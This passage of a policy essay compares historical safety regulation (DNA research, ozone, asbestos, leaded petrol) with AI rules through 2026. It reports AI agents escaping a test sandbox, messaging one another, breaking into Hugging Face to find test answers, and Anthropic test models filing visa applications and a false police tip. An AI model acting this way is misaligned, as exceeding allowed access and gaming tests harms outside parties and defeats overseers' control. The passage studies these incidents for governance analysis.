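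No army is known to have used a banned laser widely since. That may be because of the treaty, or because armies can achieve the same military result with bullets or bombs.

| Measure | Already in place or pending | Trigger and deaths | Reform lag | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA guidelines, 1976 (US) | Moratorium and interim rules | None | None | Rules came first |
| Aerosol ban, 1978 (US) | No federal limits on CFCs | None | None | Rules came first |
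| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Vienna Convention, without limits | Ozone hole, 1985: none known | 3 years 7 months | Released a pending measure |
| Embryology Act, 1990 (Britain) | Voluntary licensing | None | None | Rules came first |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | 1980 weapons treaty | None | None | Rules came first |

### Two warnings that failed

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that sharp asbestos dust was harming workers. A government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the workers examined. The rules that followed controlled dust in some factory processes, but not on the building sites where far more people later breathed it. Britain did not complete its ban on asbestos until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes decades after exposure, still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

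Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, after the chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 the compound killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey, and sales stopped the following May while a committee investigated. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead would poison the public so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research, most of which the industry then paid for. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

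Neither warning was purely a prediction, since workers were already ill or dead. That should have made it easier to act on than Berg's.

### Which conditions recur

People who study these cases might expect seven conditions to help. The table compares them across the six technologies.

| Condition | DNA | Ozone | Embryos | Lasers | Asbestos | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
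| Scientists raised the alarm about their own work | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Those facing the rules wanted them | Partly | From 1986 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cheap substitute | Weakened bacteria | New chemicals | None needed | Other weapons | For some uses | Ethanol, but less profitable |
| Existing regulator or forum | NIH | UN environment programme | No | Weapons treaty | Factory inspectors | Health service with little power |
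| Vivid earlier disaster | Hiroshima | No | No | Poison gas | Other dust diseases | Lead poisoning |
| Low commercial stakes | At first | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The four successes and leaded petrol all involved few actors, and a handful of companies controlled leaded petrol. The cases differed most clearly in how much people had to give up to obey the rule. Biologists could continue most experiments in a safer laboratory, and chemical companies could sell something else. Embryologists gave up work they could not yet do, and armies kept their other lasers. A ban on leaded petrol would have taken away a patented and very profitable product. Ethanol also prevented engine knock, but nobody could patent it for that use. A substitute therefore has to suit the companies that would sell it. The early aviation and nuclear laws also gave their industries something they wanted.

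Safety rules are easier to adopt when little money is at stake, but countries agreed to protect the ozone layer even though dozens of industries relied on CFCs by the 1980s. The warning also doesn't have to come from the scientists doing the work. The Red Cross and a few governments raised the alarm about lasers. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) similarly compares Asilomar, which scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated and which took effect a month later. Vivid comparisons seem to matter least. Pollack called the SV40 experiment a "pre-Hiroshima condition", but centuries of medical knowledge about lead poisoning did not stop leaded petrol.

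An existing regulator helped in three of the successes. But Britain had no regulator for embryo research, and its factory inspectors could not get asbestos banned.

Six famous cases cannot prove any of this. If a coin toss decided whether each of the seven conditions was present in each case, the chance that at least one condition would perfectly separate the successes from the failures would be 1 − (63/64)^7, or about 10 percent. Widening "cheap substitute" to mean "cheap to obey" after looking at the cases makes a good fit even easier to find.

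### Prevention or false alarm

When safety rules are adopted before any disaster and none follows, the rules may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. The history of recombinant DNA research is consistent with both explanations.

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, come close to calling the fear of recombinant DNA a false alarm, though Berg had led the call for a moratorium and Singer had helped to organise Asilomar. They write that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without incident, and that most experts by then agreed with those who had seen no risk. Direct evidence had also led experts at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to conclude that K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ.

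The other reading is that the precautions were reasonable given what people knew at the time, and may have prevented accidents in the early years. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and that the rules delayed research by two or three years at most. Fredrickson argues that a fair judgement of Asilomar must ignore both the later absence of harm and the later benefits of the research.

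Accident-free years under strict rules say little about which reading is right. Suppose people first gave a 10 percent chance that ordinary experiments were dangerous. If they were dangerous but containment worked, a few quiet years might be 90 percent likely. If they were harmless, quiet years were certain. The chance of danger after those years is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) = 9.1 percent,

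which is hardly lower than before. Now suppose the NIH lifts the rules, and real danger would leave only a 5 percent chance of decades without an accident. After decades without one, the chance of danger falls to

(0.09 × 0.05) ÷ (0.09 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.5 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the relaxation of the rules after 1978 is much better evidence of a false alarm than the quiet years before it. That evidence covers only ordinary experiments, because the 1982 guidelines still required prior review of some riskier ones.

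Regulators can run this test only if they can loosen a rule. According to Walters, the main fault of the 1976 guidelines may have been that they had no process for revising them. The 1978 version added one, under which the NIH published each proposed change at least 30 days before a public meeting. Berg and Singer recommend this approach for other hazards, with strict rules at first and timely changes as knowledge grows. But loosening rules step by step is a form of trial and error, so it is safe only if the first mistake is small.

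Scientists can calculate what the ozone rules prevented because they understand the chemistry. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, modelled the atmosphere with and without the treaty and found that a deep ozone hole would have opened over the Arctic too if the treaty had not existed. Scientists cannot model gene-splicing accidents or blinding lasers in a similar way.

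### Which conditions AI meets in 2026

AI partly meets the condition of few actors. Bommasani and colleagues describe the most capable models as requiring large amounts of data and computing power, and their examples from March 2025 came from eight companies, five American and three Chinese. That is a small group, but the two governments are rivals, and anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes the weights.

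Scientists have raised the alarm about their own work, as AI company employees did in a July 2026 statement reported by Nolan. They asked the government to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary, whereas Berg's group first stopped its own experiments.

Most of the evidence that the companies want rules is second-hand, such as Russell's remark to Fortune that their chief executives cannot "disarm" alone. If he is right, they have the same reason DuPont had to want a rule that also binds their rivals.

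AI does worst on the condition that best separates the successes from the failures. Biologists could switch to a weakened bacterium and count how many of the bacteria survived. AI has no comparable test. Bommasani and colleagues note that it lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so a developer cannot easily show that a safer version is safe enough, let alone sell it at the same profit. A rule that, like the 14-day limit, bans something no company yet does or needs would cost much less to obey than a licence for every large model.

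The commercial stakes are also far higher than they were for gene-splicing in 1975. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes AI as a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Stanford had filed for a patent on gene-splicing three months before Asilomar, but the first products took years to arrive. AI companies already have large businesses to protect.

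AI regulators exist but are mostly weak. The European Union has a law that covers general-purpose models. Chatham House has proposed giving national AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, which suggests they have little authority now.

Hatz found 43 works on AI governance that compare AI to nuclear weapons. The history of nuclear control is not encouraging. In 1946, when few countries could build an atomic bomb and everyone had seen what one did, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it thought the plan would preserve the American lead.

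Walters thinks the DNA guidelines worked partly because the federal government provided most of the research money, so a researcher who ignored them could lose a grant. The list of conditions omits this advantage. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. The closest equivalent to an NIH grant may be the advanced chips that developers need, and several proposals Hatz reviews would have governments control these chips much as they control the materials for nuclear weapons.

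## How AI rules have been made so far

Legislators in Europe, California and New York passed general laws on advanced AI before it had caused a disaster. Rules on chatbots followed the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. The American government has so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments in response.

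### Three laws that came first

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators expanded the duties on general-purpose models, and those duties began to apply in August 2025.

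Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, reports that some key rules have since been delayed. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and its 60-member scientific panel on the most advanced models was appointed only in June 2026.

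California's SB 53 grew out of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the expert report he then commissioned. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but they do not need approval before they release a model.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

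In all three cases, rules came before a disaster, but not quickly. More than four years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first duties on general-purpose models. California took about two years from the introduction of S.B. 1047, including the veto.

### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death.

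New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, 20 months after Setzer's death. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later. That was 22 months after Setzer's death and less than nine months after Raine's. It has similar requirements and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break and measures against sexual content. It also lets people sue companies that break it. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that could have barred children from using many chatbots.

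These lags are close to those of the early drug laws. The victims were publicly identified, and their grieving families could each point to one product from one company, as the public could with Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. It was harder to prove what caused a suicide than a poisoning, because a suicide usually has several causes, but legislators did not need proof to require a basic safeguard.

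The lawsuits partly support Chisholm's advice to try existing law first. Garcia relied on ordinary claims such as product liability and wrongful death, and a federal judge let most of them proceed in May 2025. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her in January 2026. But both states passed laws before any jury had decided such a case, and a settlement gives other companies no ruling to follow.

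At their 2026 summit, G7 leaders called for AI systems suited to the user's age, including chatbots that adapt their language for children, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Their declaration is a political commitment and does not bind companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Without instructions from any human, the agents got out of the environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

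Nobody was hurt. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's network and a few accounts elsewhere. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

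OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On July 5 OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents' activity caused an outage. It repaired the affected service and resumed testing, because those in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating.
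- On July 11 agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on July 21.

The victim therefore detected and disclosed the attack before the company running the agents knew it had happened.

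OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026, attributes the agents' behaviour partly to cheating, which training may have rewarded, and partly to their refusal to give up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Agents also adopted goals from one another, although some recognised the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

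OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. As with the emergency oxygen at Sago, people already knew of a safeguard that might have helped.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings the same day. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking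 incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. METR depended on OpenAI for access but reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the text.

These investigations count against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers cannot learn from a model's misbehaviour as NASA learned from the Apollo fire. OpenAI identified several likely causes and changed its procedures. But it could say only that training "may have contributed", while NASA's engineers could say more about a damaged wire. OpenAI also does not yet know whether its new training will work on more capable models.

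OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", even though it had a commercial reason to play it down. This partly answers Gwern's objection that people will call an event a warning only if it confirms what they already fear. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*) that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

### What the incident led to

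The clearest results are OpenAI's own changes. It locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model as capable as those in the incident uses software tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

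Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. After the breach, Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill in Congress to require a "kill switch" for AI models, but it did not attract enough support, as Parekh reports.

Some federal measures that people might associate with the incident came before it. On June 2, seven weeks before OpenAI's admission, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order does not let the government block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Also in June, the administration took the year's most forceful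 federal action on AI, using existing export control law to restrict access to two Anthropic models. It lifted the restrictions on July 1, before the break-in.

In early August the White House met with AI companies to settle how the June order would work. The resulting framework is voluntary, and the government has kept it private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September a coalition of policy groups asked the president to publish it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The meeting came two weeks after OpenAI's admission, but the framework carried out the June order, which predated the admission.

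On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a one-page White House accord of voluntary commitments, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. The Hugging Face break-in was the best known, but Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

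On October 9, Anthropic told the federal AI task force about past incidents it had discovered in late September. One of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and the rest in August. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The task force responded the same day that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, which it said was "not optional". Its statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this or what penalties a company would face (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

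The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The administration calls it the Super Intelligence Force because it prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risks and assigned one of its leaders to build a reporting system, but it discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

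On December 3 the White House announced dates for the accord's commitments. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

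The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Like the hotline of 1963, the channel requires neither country to give anything up. The White House and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention Hugging Face, and the article says only that the agreement followed weeks of public calls for stricter regulation. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

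### Why the incident did not produce a law

The incident met the condition of clear attribution better than many people had expected a warning shot to. OpenAI's records showed which models had acted and what they had done. But Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, and the public found out because OpenAI came forward, which no law required it to do.

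The existing state laws did not require disclosure because legislators wrote them for larger disasters. According to Booth, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

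A reporting threshold this high prevents regulators from learning about near misses. NASA's aviation reporting system works because pilots report mistakes that harmed nobody. If pilots had to report only events that could kill more than 50 people, many of the small errors that reveal a pattern would never reach the database.

The European Union's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether the law covered the break-in, as Parekh reports. In September the European Commission was still debating whether it needed tougher rules. Booth notes that no American law governs the security of models that companies use only internally.

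A Republican and a Democrat in the House had drafted a bill in April requiring safety testing of AI models, and Congress had dozens of other AI bills. In Kingdon's terms, the incident supplied a problem and specialists had supplied solutions, but the politics stream was missing. In September Trump called AI safety risks a "hoax" and argued that regulation would help China. The chairman of the House committee responsible for most AI bills said a vote would probably not come until 2027.

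The incident also lacked the kind of harm that has made it politically risky to oppose regulation. It had one main corporate victim, which contained the attack and then worked with OpenAI on the investigation. The 1998 rescue of Long-Term Capital Management similarly left few voters angry. Booth points out that the same behaviour could have been much worse in a hospital or power grid, but those victims were hypothetical.

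The table classifies the main measures. For the two chatbot laws, the lag runs from Setzer's death.

| Measure | Already in place or pending | Trigger and deaths | Reform lag | Type and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 (EU) | General product and data laws | None | None | Rules came first; some duties delayed |
| SB 53, 2025 (California) | S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024 | None | None | Rules came first; in force |
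| RAISE Act, 2025 (New York) | No state law on advanced models | None | None | Rules came first; takes effect January 2027 |
| Companion chatbot law, 2025 (New York) | General consumer law | Setzer, 2024: 1 | 20 months | Created the regime |
| SB 243, 2025 (California) | General consumer law | Setzer and Raine, 2024 and 2025: 2 | 22 months | Created the regime |
| Order on early access, June 2026 (US) | Voluntary testing | None | None | Voluntary; preceded the incident |
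| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies' own policies | Run of AI incidents: none | 10 weeks from OpenAI's admission | Voluntary |
| Incident-reporting demand, October 2026 (US) | White House accord | Anthropic's incidents: none | Same day | No stated penalty |
| Federal law on AI safety | Several bills | Hugging Face, 2026: none | None | No reform by early December 2026 |

### Reform lags and the speed of AI

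The White House announced deadlines for the accord less than five months after OpenAI's admission. Few of the laws in earlier sections passed that quickly, so the lack of a federal statute is weak evidence that none will come. Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 about two years after the Grand Canyon collision, and the European Community adopted its first directive on chemical accidents almost six years after Seveso.

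A two-year lag matters more if the technology changes quickly. On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

When growth is exponential, doubling its speed squares the total growth over any fixed period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the length of the tasks AI can complete used to double every six months and now doubles every three. Over two years, it would grow 256-fold instead of 16-fold. Over six years, it would grow about 17 million-fold instead of 4,000-fold. The 17 million figure is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether such growth could continue for six years. But the Seveso negotiators took six years to respond, and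 chemical plants worked much the same in 1982 as in 1976. A legislature that took that long to respond to an AI accident would be writing rules for systems very different from those that caused it.

METR's estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Better performance on well-specified tasks also does not translate directly into more danger. Even if the estimate is right, some rules would remain useful as models change. A duty to report every escape from a test environment would apply to any future model, whereas a rule tied to a fixed amount of computing power could soon cover the wrong models.

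### Learning or self-policing

People who see the response as learning can point to its speed. OpenAI stopped valuable work, let outsiders investigate and published an account that embarrassed it. The industry then accepted outside audits within ten weeks. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. In a statement published by OpenAI (2026), Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's collaboration and said no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

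Nuclear operators also responded quickly after Three Mile Island by setting up INPO. But they had a federal regulator and shared liability for accidents. AI companies have neither, so a company that does well in an audit has less reason to insist that its rivals do too.

The incidents also continued. Nineteen of the Anthropic test model's visa applications came in August, the month after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic did not discover them until late September. By then OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July, according to Parekh. The second pause could mean that OpenAI had become more careful, that its first repairs had not been enough, or both.

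Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. Wray (2026) writes in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* that developers should test for risks and limit what systems may do on their own before something goes wrong. Wray cites a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, although wider use of AI and better reporting could explain some of the increase.

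Bores welcomed OpenAI's decision to disclose the break-in but wrote that the law "shouldn't give them a choice". His objection also applies to the accord. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", but until Congress or an agency makes them, a company can break its promise to meet the December deadline without breaking any law. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".
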